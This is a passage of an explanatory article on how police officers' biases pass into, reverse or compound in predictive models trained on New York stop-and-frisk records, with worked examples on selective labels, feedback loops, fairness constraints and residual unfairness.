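*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) showed that, under certain assumptions, a model trained on biased decisions will repeat the bias under the second and third options but not under the first. Many critics of predictive models expect this "bias in, bias out" result whichever option the analyst picks.

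### How an officer's bias reaches the model

In Rambachan and Roth's model, each person has recorded characteristics X, such as age and location, and unrecorded ones U, such as nervous behavior, which only the officer sees. R is 1 if the person is black and 0 if white. Y is 1 if the person is carrying contraband.

Finding contraband is worth 1 to the officer, and each search costs c. A biased officer acts as if searching a black person brought an extra reward τ (tau). The officer therefore searches when

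P(Y = 1 | X, U, R) ≥ c − τR

If c is 10 percent and τ is 9 percentage points, the officer searches white people whose risk is at least 10 percent and black people whose risk is at least 1 percent. The extra reward τ can represent dislike of black people, a belief that searching them has fewer downsides, or a tendency to overestimate their risk by a constant amount.

Suppose 1,000 black people look identical in the records. Half have a 20 percent risk and half have a 2 percent risk, and only an officer at the scene can tell the two groups apart.

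| | Unbiased officers (threshold 10%) | Biased officers (threshold 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| People searched | 500 | 1,000 |
| People found with contraband | 100 | 110 |
| Label 1: contraband, among people searched | 20% | 11% |
| Label 2: search, among everyone | 50% | 100% |
| Label 3: searched and contraband found, among everyone | 10% | 11% |

The last three rows are the predictions a model would learn for all 1,000 people. Rambachan and Roth proved a theorem for each label, writing S = 1 for a search:

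1. P(Y = 1 | X, R = 1, S = 1) falls or stays the same as τ rises. More biased officers produce a model that is more lenient toward black people, which Rambachan and Roth call **bias reversal**.
2. P(S = 1 | X, R = 1) rises or stays the same as τ rises. More biased officers produce a harsher model, which is **bias inheritance**.
3. P(Y = 1 and S = 1 | X, R = 1) also rises or stays the same, so this label leads to inheritance too.

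The predictions for white people do not change, because τ does not affect whom officers search among them.

The first theorem follows from how officers choose whom to search. The risk the model learns is the true average for people with the same recorded characteristics, plus an excess that arises because officers search the riskiest of them. In the example, the true average is 11 percent and unbiased officers create an excess of 9 percentage points. As the threshold for searching falls, less risky people enter the data and the excess shrinks, reaching zero when officers search everyone. The other two theorems hold because a lower threshold adds searches without removing any, and an added search can't reduce the number of finds.

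Suppose a department then searches everyone whose predicted contraband risk is at least 15 percent. With the first label, it would search all 1,000 people if the model were trained on the unbiased officers' data, and none if it were trained on the biased officers' data. With the second label and a cutoff of 75 percent, the results would be reversed.

In the 2011 data, the choice of label changes how women's predicted risk compares with men's. Officers frisked women less often than men but found guns in a larger share of those frisks. A model trained on frisks to predict whether a gun was found would rate women as riskier than men, while a model trained to predict who was frisked would rate them as less risky. A model using the third label would rate the two about the same. The theorems would lead us to expect the first two results if officers wanted stronger grounds before frisking a woman,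 but there were too few gun finds among women to tell whether they did.

Bias against a group can also lead a model to favor that group when discrimination produces fewer labels instead of more. A hiring manager who is biased against black applicants hires only those who seem exceptional. A model trained on employees' performance will then overestimate how well other black applicants with similar résumés would do, and will recommend more of them. More bias makes these predictions more favorable but less accurate, whereas in the search example it makes them more accurate, because officers who search everyone reveal the true average.

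### Undoing searches in the New York records

Rambachan and Roth tested the theorems on stops from 2008 to 2013, which included more than 350,000 searches. Nobody knows how biased each officer was, so they created artificial datasets with different amounts of bias:

1. They kept the stops in which officers had searched a black or non-Hispanic white person, and split them at random into two parts.
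2. On the first part, they trained a logistic regression to predict contraband from the person's characteristics, the time and place, and the officer's stated reasons for the stop.
3. They used it to estimate the risk for each person in the second part. If the estimate was no higher than a threshold set for the person's race, they "undid" the search, treating it as if it had never happened.
4. They trained a new model for each of the three labels, this time leaving out the officer's reasons, which played the part of the unrecorded information U.

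They repeated this with different pairs of thresholds. Each pair kept half of the searches, and black people made up 80 to 95 percent of those kept. They measured each model's harshness by the share of black people it placed in the riskier half. As the simulated bias grew, that share fell for the model that predicted contraband among people searched and rose for the other two.

Unlike the theorems, the simulation fixed the total number of searches, so raising black people's share meant searching fewer white people, and so setting a higher threshold for searching them. The first theorem implies that the model would then overestimate white people's risk by more. Some of the apparent leniency toward black people therefore comes from added harshness toward white people.

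The stated reasons are also an imperfect record of what officers saw, because officers wrote them after the search. Rambachan and Roth chose the amount of bias, so their simulation shows that the mechanism works with realistic data, but not how much it affected any actual model of New York stops.

### When bias reversal fails

The theorems compare models trained on searches by more and less biased officers, but do not show that any of the models is fair. If the example also included 1,000 white people with the same mix of risks, and officers applied the 10 percent threshold to them, the model trained on the biased officers' searches would learn a risk of 20 percent for white people and 11 percent for black people, although the true average is 11 percent for both. A model trained on unbiased officers' searches would be wrong by the same amount for both groups. Rambachan and Roth take no position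 on whether a given model is fair, and argue only that if the model from biased officers is unfair to black people, the model from unbiased officers is at least as unfair to them.

The theorems also assume a particular kind of prejudice, in which officers judge risk well but require less of it before searching black people. Random errors in their judgment do not change the conclusions, provided the errors are unrelated to the person's actual risk and follow a fairly ordinary distribution, such as a bell curve. Rambachan and Roth acknowledge that other kinds of discrimination, including stereotypes, may lead to different conclusions. For instance, prejudiced officers might watch black people more closely. Suppose inattentive officers search 300 of the 1,000 black people more or less at random, and the model learns a risk of 11 percent. If prejudiced officers instead watch the same people closely,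 identify the 500 riskier ones and search them, the model learns a risk of 20 percent. More bias then produces a harsher model, even with the first label.

Leaving race out of the features can also change the direction. If the other features reveal race perfectly, the theorems still apply. If they reveal it only partly, the result depends on which additional people the biased officers search. Suppose 900 black and 100 white people live in precinct A, and 100 black and 900 white people live in precinct B. Every group has the same mix of people with a 20 percent risk of carrying contraband and people with a 2 percent risk. The model predicts contraband among people searched, using only the precinct as a feature.

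| Officers search | Predicted risk in A | Predicted risk in B | Average for black people | Average for white people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the riskier half of each group | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Also all other black people in A | 11.5% | 20% | 12.3% | 19.1% |
| Also all other black people in B | 20% | 18.4% | 19.8% | 18.5% |

Extra searches in A, a mostly black precinct, lower the prediction there, so black people benefit. If the extra searches are in B instead, most of the benefit goes to the white people who live there, and black people end up with the higher average score. The second pattern is plausible in New York, where the Thurgood Marshall Institute suspected that officers treat black people as out of place in white neighborhoods.

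### Labels that record a police decision

All of this assumes that officers record contraband correctly. They could plant evidence on black people or overlook it on white people. If the officers who searched all 1,000 black people also planted contraband on a tenth of the 890 who had none, the records would show 199 finds. The model would learn a risk of 19.9 percent, almost as high as with unbiased officers, and the reversal would nearly disappear.

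**Label bias** is a systematic difference between the recorded label and the outcome the analyst cares about. Arrest is the standard example, because it depends on what the police did as well as what the person did. In *Fair and Effective Policing for Neighborhood Safety*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained a model on the New York records, using an arrest or summons as the sign of guilt. They recognized that officers had searched black people disproportionately, and weighted the records to make the people searched and not searched more alike. Such weights address bias in who gets searched, but do not correct the racial disparity in arrests that the Floyd ruling reported.

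When a label is biased, extra information can make a model worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, explain how this can happen with neighborhoods. Suppose two people each have two past arrests, but one lives where police make an arrest for half of all offenses and the other where they make one for a tenth. The first has probably committed about 4 offenses and the second about 20. If people everywhere average 10 offenses, and each person's future offending falls halfway between their past and that average, the first will commit about 7 offenses and be arrested for 3.5 of them, while the second will commit about 15 and be arrested for 1.5. A model that uses neighborhood to predict arrests will therefore rate the first person as the higher risk, although the second will commit more offenses. A model that uses only past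 arrests would rate them equally.

| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | 2 | 2 |
| Past offenses | 4 | 20 |
| Expected future offenses | 7 | 15 |
| Expected future arrests | 3.5 | 1.5 |

A model that uses the neighborhood will correctly predict more arrests for the first person. Anyone who reads the score as a forecast of crime will conclude that this person is more dangerous, when in fact the second person is. A model without the neighborhood gives both people the same score, which is a smaller mistake.

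Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derived a rule for such cases. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the recorded substitute, Z the feature in question and X the other features. If the model's prediction is linear in Z, the analyst should leave Z out when

sign Cov(Y, Z | X) = − sign Cov(Y′, Z | X)

In words, among people who are alike in other respects, the feature is positively associated with the recorded outcome and negatively associated with the true one, or the reverse. The analyst can calculate the association with the recorded outcome from the data, but must make an assumption about the association with the true outcome because nobody observed it. In a test using records of 25,918 people arrested for felonies in one US county, the researchers had to simulate true offending, and the best choice of features depended on how strongly they assumed neighborhood affects crime.

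Features that reveal a person's group can also carry label bias into a model. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) finds that models that score applications are more likely to inherit bias from their labels when their inputs implicitly encode group membership, such as the applicant's sex. In the stop files, precinct implicitly encodes race, and height and weight implicitly encode sex.

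Contraband found in a search is therefore a better label than arrest, but an analyst has to check which people the label covers. The weapon model trained on New York stops covers everyone officers stopped on suspicion of having a weapon, including people they never frisked. For the decision to stop, the model uses Rambachan and Roth's first label, which can reverse bias, but for the decision to frisk it uses their third, which can pass bias on.

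### How much the missing outcomes could change

The records don't contain enough information to correct for the people whom officers did not search. In the example with unbiased officers, the records show that officers found contraband on 100 of the 500 people they searched, but not whether the other 500 had any. The true rate could be anywhere from 10 percent, if none of those 500 had contraband, to 60 percent, if all of them did. Using the third label amounts to assuming that none did.

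Narrowing this range takes further assumptions. According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), selectively labeled data can give an exact answer about a model's accuracy and fairness if two conditions hold. The choice of whom to search must be unrelated to the outcome among people with the same recorded characteristics, and everyone must have had some chance of being searched. Neither condition is realistic for stops, because officers act on behavior that the files do not record and almost never stop people who show no sign of anything unusual.

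The second condition is a problem even if officers see nothing beyond the recorded data. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova proposed a way around it in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, which is to fill in missing labels where experts consistently make the same decision. For stops, that could mean assuming that people whom officers nearly always let pass are unarmed. This is sensible if officers agree because they are right, but if their agreement comes from a shared prejudice, the filled-in labels will contain that prejudice.

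Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues instead used differences in leniency between decision-makers. Their method, called *contraction*, starts with the most lenient judge, who releases most defendants, so most outcomes are known. The model then chooses which of the released defendants to detain, until the release rate matches a stricter judge's, and the analyst compares the results. The police equivalent would start with officers who search nearly everyone they stop. But the method needs decision-makers with similar cases, and officers patrol different places. The public stop files also do not identify officers.

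*Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models* (Khan, Tamer and Yao, 2024) uses two linked equations, one for whether the decision-maker acts and one for the outcome. The equations allow unrecorded factors to affect both, as when an officer searches someone because of a cue that also predicts contraband. A revised version from September 2025 applies the method to police stops collected by the Stanford Open Policing Project. The method requires the unrecorded factors to be independent of the recorded ones, which would not hold if nervousness around police is more common in some neighborhoods or racial groups. It also needs data on people whom officers did not select. Stop records provide this for searches, because they include people who were stopped but not searched, but they don't include people who were never stopped.

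### Feedback from predictions to new data

So far the model has learned from decisions that officers made without it. Once a department acts on the model's predictions, those predictions affect which data the department collects next. Researchers have studied this *feedback loop* mainly in predictive policing, where departments use software to choose where to patrol.

Kristian Lum and William Isaac carried out the best-known simulation in *To predict and serve?* (2016). They used the published algorithm of PredPol, a company that sold such software. It treats crimes somewhat like earthquakes, which raise the chance of aftershocks nearby:

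predicted rate = μ + Σ θω exp(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the area's background rate, and each past incident at time tᵢ adds an amount that fades over time. The parameters θ and ω set how large that amount is and how fast it fades.

Lum and Isaac applied the algorithm to police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. For comparison, they estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly, but two largely nonwhite, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city. The algorithm would have sent police to the same areas. Black people would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white people, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

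That result shows bias inherited from the original records, without any feedback. To simulate feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would discover 20 percent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the algorithm's data. The predicted gap between targeted and other areas then grew steadily wider than it had been without the added crimes.

According to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol objected that it left drug crimes out of its predictions because police can enforce drug laws selectively. The Markup (2021) also noted that the study did not involve the company's actual predictions. Lum, who worked at the human rights research group HRDAG, replied in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the study used drug crime because surveys offer an independent measure of it. She argued that other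 crimes would not avoid the problem, because reports from the public are also uneven.

Two of PredPol's founders and a colleague studied real arrests in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler used an experiment in three Los Angeles police divisions from 2011 to 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 small target areas picked by either the algorithm or a human analyst, with the choice between them made at random. The racial makeup of the people arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. This is good evidence that the software did not make arrests more skewed than the analysts' maps did. The experiment was not a good test of Lum and Isaac's loop, because the software used crimes mostly reported by the public. The comparison would also miss any bias the software shared with the analysts.

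In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) used a mathematical model to explain why a feedback loop can run away. In the model, one officer visits area A or area B each day. The officer chooses by drawing a ball from an urn, which contains one ball for every recorded incident, marked with its area. The officer puts the ball back and goes to that area. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball for that area goes into the urn.

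If the areas have equal crime rates and the urn starts with one ball for each, every long-run split of visits is equally likely, because early luck determines where the officer goes and therefore what the officer finds. If an officer finds crime on 10 percent of visits to A and 11 percent of visits to B, B eventually receives all the visits, although its fair share, in proportion to crime, would be 52.4 percent.

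With rates this close, the loop is very slow. If each area started with 100 balls, B's share would typically reach 99 percent only after more than 10²¹ recorded incidents. The loop is much faster when the rates differ more and the software discards old incidents. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland areas with estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, removing 1 percent of the balls each day. Within 1,000 days, nearly all visits went to the first area, although its fair share was 57 percent.

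Reports from residents weaken the feedback loop because they come in regardless of where the officer is. In the example with crime rates of 10 and 11 percent, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives B 53.6 percent of the visits if reports and discoveries count equally and both match the true crime rates. That is close to the fair share of 52.4 percent, so the runaway result depends heavily on using only the crime that police discover.

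They also proposed a remedy: discarding discoveries in proportion to how often police visit. Suppose police spend 90 days in area A and 10 in area B, and discover a crime on half the days in each. They record 45 incidents in A and 5 in B. Discarding 90 percent of A's incidents and 10 percent of B's leaves 4.5 in each, which correctly shows equal crime rates. In simulations, this brought both the urn model and PredPol's algorithm close to the true rates. The remedy works only if officers discover crime equally well in every area, which biased officers may not do.

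More recent work finds that feedback can push patrols toward either black or white neighborhoods, depending on which crimes are in the data. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore using real crime records. In eight scenarios, they compared PredPol's algorithm with *hot spots policing*, which sends officers to places with many recent crimes. PredPol's algorithm detected the largest share of crimes in seven scenarios and had the smallest racial gap in police presence in five, but its bias generally grew faster than that of hot spots policing. When the data included only aggravated assaults, PredPol's patrols drifted toward black neighborhoods. With all crimes included, they drifted toward white neighborhoods in most scenarios.

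Feedback thus widens any gap in recorded crime between areas, and the area with more recorded crime need not be a black neighborhood. However, Semsar and colleagues treated the recorded crimes as all the crime there was and assumed that residents everywhere report 40 percent of it. If the original records already overstated crime in black neighborhoods, the simulation would not reveal that.

### Which parts carry over to stops

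Stop records resemble the version of the urn that produces a runaway loop, since every row comes from an officer's decision and many stops begin without any call from the public. Whether the loop occurs depends on what the model learns to predict. Suppose police make 900 stops in precinct A and 100 in precinct B, and find a weapon in 3 percent of the stops in each. A model that predicts the number of weapons found would give 27 for A and 3 for B, and would again send nine tenths of the officers to A. A model that predicts the chance of finding a weapon per stop would give 3 percent for both and favor neither.

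Predicting the chance of a weapon avoids that loop but creates another problem. If 3 percent of stops in a precinct would find a weapon, there is about a one in five chance that the first 50 find none. A model trained on those stops might estimate the risk as near zero, and a department that followed it would end such stops and never discover the mistake. If the estimate is too high, the stops continue, and their repeated failure to find weapons corrects it. Errors that spare people from stops therefore last longer than errors that expose them to stops, as long as officers record the results honestly.

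A model that predicts officers' decisions isn't corrected by what officers find, because the results of a search don't affect the label. If the model recommends searching a group because officers used to search it, and officers follow the recommendation, the next round of data will contain even more searches of that group. The model can keep recommending these searches even if officers never find anything.

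*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies feedback and selective labels together. Earlier work had shown that repeated retraining can settle on a stable model if people's behavior does not react too strongly to the model and the analyst sees every outcome. Valdrighi and colleagues proved that if the analyst sees outcomes only for people above the model's threshold, a single round of retraining can produce a model as far from the right one as the allowed settings permit, even if nobody changes their behavior. Their proof uses an extreme invented case, so it does not show what typically happens.

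Their remedy is to give each person with no outcome a range of possible risks and to train the model against the worst case within that range. The resulting model stays within a known distance of the right one, and the distance shrinks as the ranges narrow. In a simulated lending program, the method performed almost as well as retraining with every outcome known. But it requires the characteristics of the people turned down, which a bank has from their applications but the police don't have for the people they don't stop.

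A bank can also approve a few randomly chosen applicants whom its model would reject, to find out whether the model is wrong about them. Police cannot lawfully run a similar test, because a stop made only to gather data would lack reasonable suspicion.

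## Adjusting a model for fairness and testing it beyond the people stopped

With random stops ruled out, an analyst has to train a model on the stops officers chose to make. Analysts usually then compare the model's errors between racial groups and adjust the model until the errors match. Researchers have tried several such adjustments on the New York records, but most checked the results only on other people whom police had stopped. A model used to decide whom to stop would apply to everyone in the city.

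### Fairness rules and ways to enforce them

When a model flags people for officers to stop and search, the simplest fairness rule, *parity*, requires it to flag the same share of every group. Ren and colleagues object that this ignores any real difference between groups in how often people commit crimes. In 2016 Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed two rules that account for the true outcome.

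**Equal opportunity** requires equal error rates for people with the favorable outcome, which here means having no weapon:

P(flagged | no weapon, group A) = P(flagged | no weapon, group B)

**Equalized odds** also requires equal rates for people who do have a weapon:

P(flagged | weapon, group A) = P(flagged | weapon, group B)

Equal opportunity requires that an unarmed person's risk of being searched not depend on race. Equalized odds also requires that an armed person's chance of going unnoticed not depend on race.

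Hardt and his colleagues enforce these rules after training by giving each group its own threshold. Suppose an analyst has the model's scores for 1,000 unarmed white people and 1,000 unarmed black people.

| Flag everyone whose estimated risk is above | Unarmed white people flagged | Unarmed black people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 210 | 100 |
| 5% | 150 | 60 |
| 7% | 100 | 30 |

A single threshold of 5 percent flags 15 percent of unarmed white people and 6 percent of unarmed black people. To flag 10 percent of each, the analyst sets the threshold at 7 percent for white people and 3 percent for black people. These thresholds might flag 60 percent of armed white people but 50 percent of armed black people, which would violate equalized odds. Matching both rates usually means making predictions less accurate for one group, for instance by deciding some cases at random.

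Group thresholds are a *post-processing* method, because they change only how the police use the scores. *Pre-processing* methods alter the training data, and *in-processing* methods build the fairness rule into the training itself. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) compared seven methods of these three kinds on 44 datasets, training 5,440 models. No method was consistently best, and often the adjustment barely changed anything. Every method's results were affected by how well the other features predict the protected attribute. In the stop records, precinct strongly predicts race, so an adjustment that worked on loan data may not work here.

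### Fair classifiers trained on the stop records

In *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017) proposed judging fairness by what each group would choose instead of by equality. They trained separate classifiers for black and white people on weapon stops from 2012, with "weapon found" as the label. They counted a prediction that someone had no weapon as a benefit, since the police would then leave that person alone.

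A pair of classifiers offers *preferred treatment* if neither group would benefit more from the other group's classifier. If the classifier for black people clears 80 percent of them and the one for white people would clear only 70 percent, black people would not benefit from switching. The pair offers *preferred impact* if each group does at least as well as it would under parity. If parity would clear 50 percent of each group, clearing 70 percent of one and 55 percent of the other is unequal but leaves both better off. Zafar and colleagues borrowed these ideas from economic theories of fair division and bargaining.

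On the stop records, the classifiers with preferred treatment were about as accurate as classifiers trained without any fairness rule, while requiring parity lowered accuracy considerably. Classifiers with preferred impact were also more accurate than those with parity, by a wider margin than on the COMPAS or Adult datasets.

But weapons are far more common in this experiment's data than in real stops. Officers found a weapon in only 3 percent of the 84,869 stops, so a classifier could score well by predicting that no one had a weapon. To avoid this, Zafar and colleagues kept all the stops in which officers found a weapon and discarded over 96 percent of the rest.

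| Stops in 2012 | Original data | Share with a weapon | Balanced data | Share with a weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 79,450 | 3% | 4,869 | 43% |
| White people | 5,419 | 15% | 963 | 83% |
| Total | 84,869 | 3% | 5,832 | 50% |

Balancing the classes is a common way to compare training methods, and the comparison between fairness rules may well hold. But the accuracy figures are for data in which half of the people stopped are armed, unlike in the city's actual stops. Only 160 unarmed white people remain in the data, too few to say much about how a classifier treats them.

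Without a fairness rule, the classifiers cleared a larger share of black people than of white people. Zafar and colleagues noted that this kind of unfairness was unexpected and attributed it to the higher hit rate for white people. If that hit rate reflects the double standard that the threshold tests found, the classifiers rated black people as lower risk because officers had stopped them on weaker evidence.

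An experiment on a balanced sample of 5,832 stops from the same year shows that a fairness adjustment can take this leniency away. In *Loss-Aversively Fair Classification*, Ali, Zafar and colleagues (2019) first applied equal opportunity, then added a condition that no group may end up worse off than before. They based the condition on behavioral economics research, which finds that people mind a loss more than they welcome a gain of the same size.

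| Classifier | Unarmed white people cleared | Unarmed black people cleared | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness rule | 69% | 82% | 74.4% |
| Equal opportunity | 72% | 76% | 71.4% |
| Equal opportunity, no group worse off | 81% | 84% | 71% |

Equal opportunity narrowed the gap mostly by making results worse for black people, as the classifier wrongly flagged 24 percent of those who were unarmed, up from 18 percent. With the added condition, both groups did better and accuracy barely fell further. But the rates in the table imply that the share of armed people the classifier caught fell from about 67 percent to about 58 percent, which the accuracy figures don't show. The rates for white people are also based on only about 48 unarmed people in each test.

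"Worse off" here means worse off than under the unadjusted classifier. New Yorkers would be more likely to compare a new system with what officers do now, but the experiment did not test that comparison.

### Asking what would have happened to someone of another race

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, defined fairness for individuals instead of groups. A prediction is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another race. In symbols, with A for race, X for the other recorded features and U for hidden factors that race does not affect:

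P(Ŷ with A set to a | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ with A set to a′ | X = x, A = a)

Goel and colleagues also changed the race in their records, but they left every other feature as it was. Kusner and colleagues change whatever race influences as well. This requires a *causal graph*, a diagram of which factors affect which others. The calculation has three steps:

1. Use the person's record to estimate the hidden factors.
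2. Change the person's race.
3. Work out what the other features and the prediction would then have been.

Leaving race out of a model may not make it fair. Suppose aggressive drivers like red cars, and so do drivers of one race, who are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars will overcharge drivers of that race. If the insurer's model includes each driver's race, it can subtract the part of the preference for red that race explains and keep the part that reflects aggression. The same problem could arise with the reasons officers record on stop forms. If officers tick "furtive movements" more readily for black men, a model that omits race will overestimate those men's risk.

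Kusner and colleagues illustrated their approach with 38,609 stops of men in 2014. In their graph, race and one hidden factor, which they call "criminality", influence whether officers frisk, search, use force on or arrest a man. Criminality also affects whether he has a weapon, and the researchers assume that it is unrelated to race. A predictor based on criminality alone would therefore be counterfactually fair, but they did not test one. They used the graph to estimate how many of the men police would have arrested if all the men had been the same race.

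| | Arrests | Share of the 38,609 men |
|---|---|---|
| Actual arrests | 5,659 | 14.7% |
| Estimate if all had been white | 3,722 | 9.6% |
| Estimate if all had been black Hispanic | 6,439 | 16.7% |

As a measure of discrimination in arrests, the gap between the two estimates adds little to the raw arrest rates, which were 12.1 percent for white men and 19.8 percent for black Hispanic men. The graph makes criminality unrelated to race, so it attributes the whole difference in arrest rates to race. The model also appears to fit the data poorly, because it estimates 3,722 arrests for an all-white group, while the actual white arrest rate would give about 4,670.

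Kusner and colleagues say that the graph has no solid theoretical basis and is only an illustration. It assumes that criminality is unrelated to race, which is especially doubtful among people police have stopped. Even if this were true of all New Yorkers, officers who stop black men on weaker grounds would add more black men with low criminality to the records. The model would then understate how much more readily officers arrest a black man than a similar white man.

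### A finding of no bias in arrests

*Data Transparency and Fairness Analysis of the NYPD Stop-and-Frisk Program* (Badr and Sharma, 2022) examines arrest decisions, with race and gender as protected attributes. Badr and Sharma applied measures of bias and methods for reducing it, and concluded that the dataset is not biased against non-white and Hispanic people. They suggested that police could use their method to make fairer decisions before arresting anyone.

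A study of people already stopped cannot support such a broad conclusion. It can show at most that officers treated people alike after stopping them, and even that is hard to establish. As in the earlier frisk example, police could discriminate in both whom they stop and whom they arrest, yet extra stops on weak grounds could make the arrest rates equal.

Using arrest as the label creates a further problem, because equal opportunity accepts the label as the truth and so does not remedy unequal enforcement. Suppose police stop 100 white and 100 black people who are carrying marijuana, and arrest 20 of the white people and 40 of the black people. A model that predicts exactly these arrests makes no errors, so it satisfies both equal opportunity and equalized odds, but it has learned to recommend arresting twice as many black people as white people for the same offense. Kusner and colleagues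 make the same point about neighborhoods, where a clean record may only mean that the police never caught someone.

There is evidence that such label bias can be large. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) compared otherwise similar black and white people in the COMPAS data and found a gap in recorded reoffending of 12 to 19 percent, depending on the method. The gap is similar in size to earlier estimates of racial bias in arrests, which the article treats as strong evidence, but not proof, that such bias caused it. For New York, the racial disparity in arrests reported in the Floyd ruling is also evidence against a finding of no bias.

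Researchers need other data to study the people police did not stop. *The Cross-Context Threshold Test* (2026), a variant of the threshold test, uses the same stops and census figures as Pierson and colleagues to detect discrimination by officers. Population figures can also help test whether a classifier that looks fair among people stopped would be fair to the rest of the city.

### Why equal error rates among people stopped need not hold for the city

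Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, asked what happens when an analyst equalizes a model's error rates in the training data and the police then apply the model to a different population. They call the inequality that appears in that population **residual unfairness**.

It can arise from geography alone. Suppose a city has one heavily policed precinct, and a model wrongly flags 10 percent of the innocent people police have stopped in each of two groups.

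| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent people flagged in the heavily policed precinct | 20% | 11% |
| Innocent people flagged elsewhere | 5% | 6% |
| Stopped innocent people who are in that precinct | one third | four fifths |
| **Innocent people flagged, among those stopped** | **10%** | **10%** |
| Innocent residents who live in that precinct | 10% | 50% |
| **Innocent people flagged, citywide** | **6.5%** | **8.5%** |

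The model satisfies equal opportunity among people stopped, but in the wider population it would wrongly flag innocent members of group B about 30 percent more often than innocent members of group A. This happens because the stops include too many people from the heavily policed precinct, which distorts group A's error rate more than group B's.

Kallus and Zhou proved that, for any model adjusted this way to satisfy equal opportunity, the residual unfairness is the difference between the two groups' distortions. Here A's rate falls by 3.5 percentage points from the people stopped to the city as a whole, and B's falls by 1.5 points, which leaves B worse off by 2 points. If both rates had fallen by the same amount, the model would have stayed fair.

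Analysts usually test a classifier by setting aside a random part of the data and measuring the errors there. This cannot show how the classifier would perform beyond the people stopped, because a random part of the stop records has the same excess of people from heavily policed precincts as the rest.

### Disparate benefit of the doubt

Kallus and Zhou's main claim is that residual unfairness tends to harm the same group that the police treated worse. They attribute this to what they call **disparate benefit of the doubt**. Police give an innocent person the benefit of the doubt by letting them pass despite some grounds for suspicion. If police do this less often for one group, the innocent people they stop from that group will look less suspicious, on average, than those they stop from other groups.

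Suppose two groups are identical, and 10 percent of innocent residents in each look suspicious based on the traits that the records cover. Police require stronger grounds to stop members of group A than members of group B, so half of the innocent people they stop from A look suspicious, compared with a fifth from B. An analyst sets a separate threshold for each group that flags 10 percent of the innocent people stopped in that group.

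| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent people stopped | 100 | 100 |
| Those who look suspicious | 50 | 20 |
| Those the adjusted model flags | 10 of the 50 | 10 of the 20 |
| Suspicious-looking innocent people flagged | 20% | 50% |
| Innocent residents flagged, citywide | 2% | 5% |

The adjusted model flags innocent members of B two and a half times as often as innocent members of A, although the groups are identical. The adjustment causes this disparity, because with A's threshold for everyone, the model would flag 2 percent of innocent residents in both groups. Among the people police stopped, however, that single threshold would flag 10 percent of A and 4 percent of B. An analyst who saw only the stops would think the model favored B and would lower B's threshold to correct the apparent bias.

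Kallus and Zhou state the condition in terms of error rates. For a given threshold, let Δ be the share of innocent people wrongly flagged among those stopped from a group, minus the same share among the group's residents citywide. The *strong* version of the condition holds if Δ is never negative for A, never positive for B, and not always zero for both. Innocent people stopped from A then look more suspicious than A's innocent residents, while those stopped from B look less suspicious than B's. Police who choose sensibly would not produce this pattern, because they would stop the more suspicious-looking people in both groups. The *weak* version, which the example satisfies, requires only that Δ be larger for A than for B over the range of thresholds the analyst might use.

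In a simulation of 100,000 loan applicants, the weak version was enough to cause harm at most useful approval rates. Adjustments that equalized approval rates for creditworthy applicants across groups in the training data, at any rate between 58 and 95 percent, left the disadvantaged group worse off among all applicants.

The same reasoning applies to people who do have a weapon. If police overlook suspicious behavior by white people in this group, the records will understate how often a model misses them. Kallus and Zhou call this *disparate suspicion*. Because of it, a model can satisfy equalized odds among people stopped but violate them in the city as a whole.

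Not every bias in whom police stop leads to residual unfairness. If police stopped 20 percent of black people and 5 percent of white people, choosing at random within each group, the people stopped would still be typical of their groups, so error rates that were equal among them would also be equal across the city. Which group is harmed also depends on how people are selected. In a test with credit card records, Kallus and Zhou removed the 10 percent of cardholders with the lowest incomes, and the adjusted model disadvantaged younger people. When they instead removed those with the lowest income per dependent, it disadvantaged older people. An analyst therefore can't assume that the group police stop most often will fare worst, and has to estimate the error rates for the city.

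### Reweighting the stops to match the city

To make these estimates, Kallus and Zhou give more weight to stops of people who are underrepresented in the records. For a person in group a with recorded features x, the weight is:

w(x, a) = P(T = 1 | x, a) ÷ P(Z = 1 | x, a)

T is 1 for someone in the target population, and Z is 1 for someone in the training data. The estimated error rate for innocent people in group a is then:

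citywide rate = Σ w(xᵢ, a) × flaggedᵢ ÷ Σ w(xᵢ, a)

Both sums run over the innocent people stopped from that group, and "flagged" is 1 if the model flags the person and 0 otherwise. Multiplying all of a group's weights by the same number doesn't change the result, so the analyst needs only the relative weights. In the precinct example, a precinct's relative weight is its share of the group's innocent residents divided by its share of the group's innocent people stopped.

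| | Innocent people stopped | Flagged | Weight | Weighted total | Weighted flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, heavily policed precinct | 100 | 20 | 0.3 | 30 | 6 |
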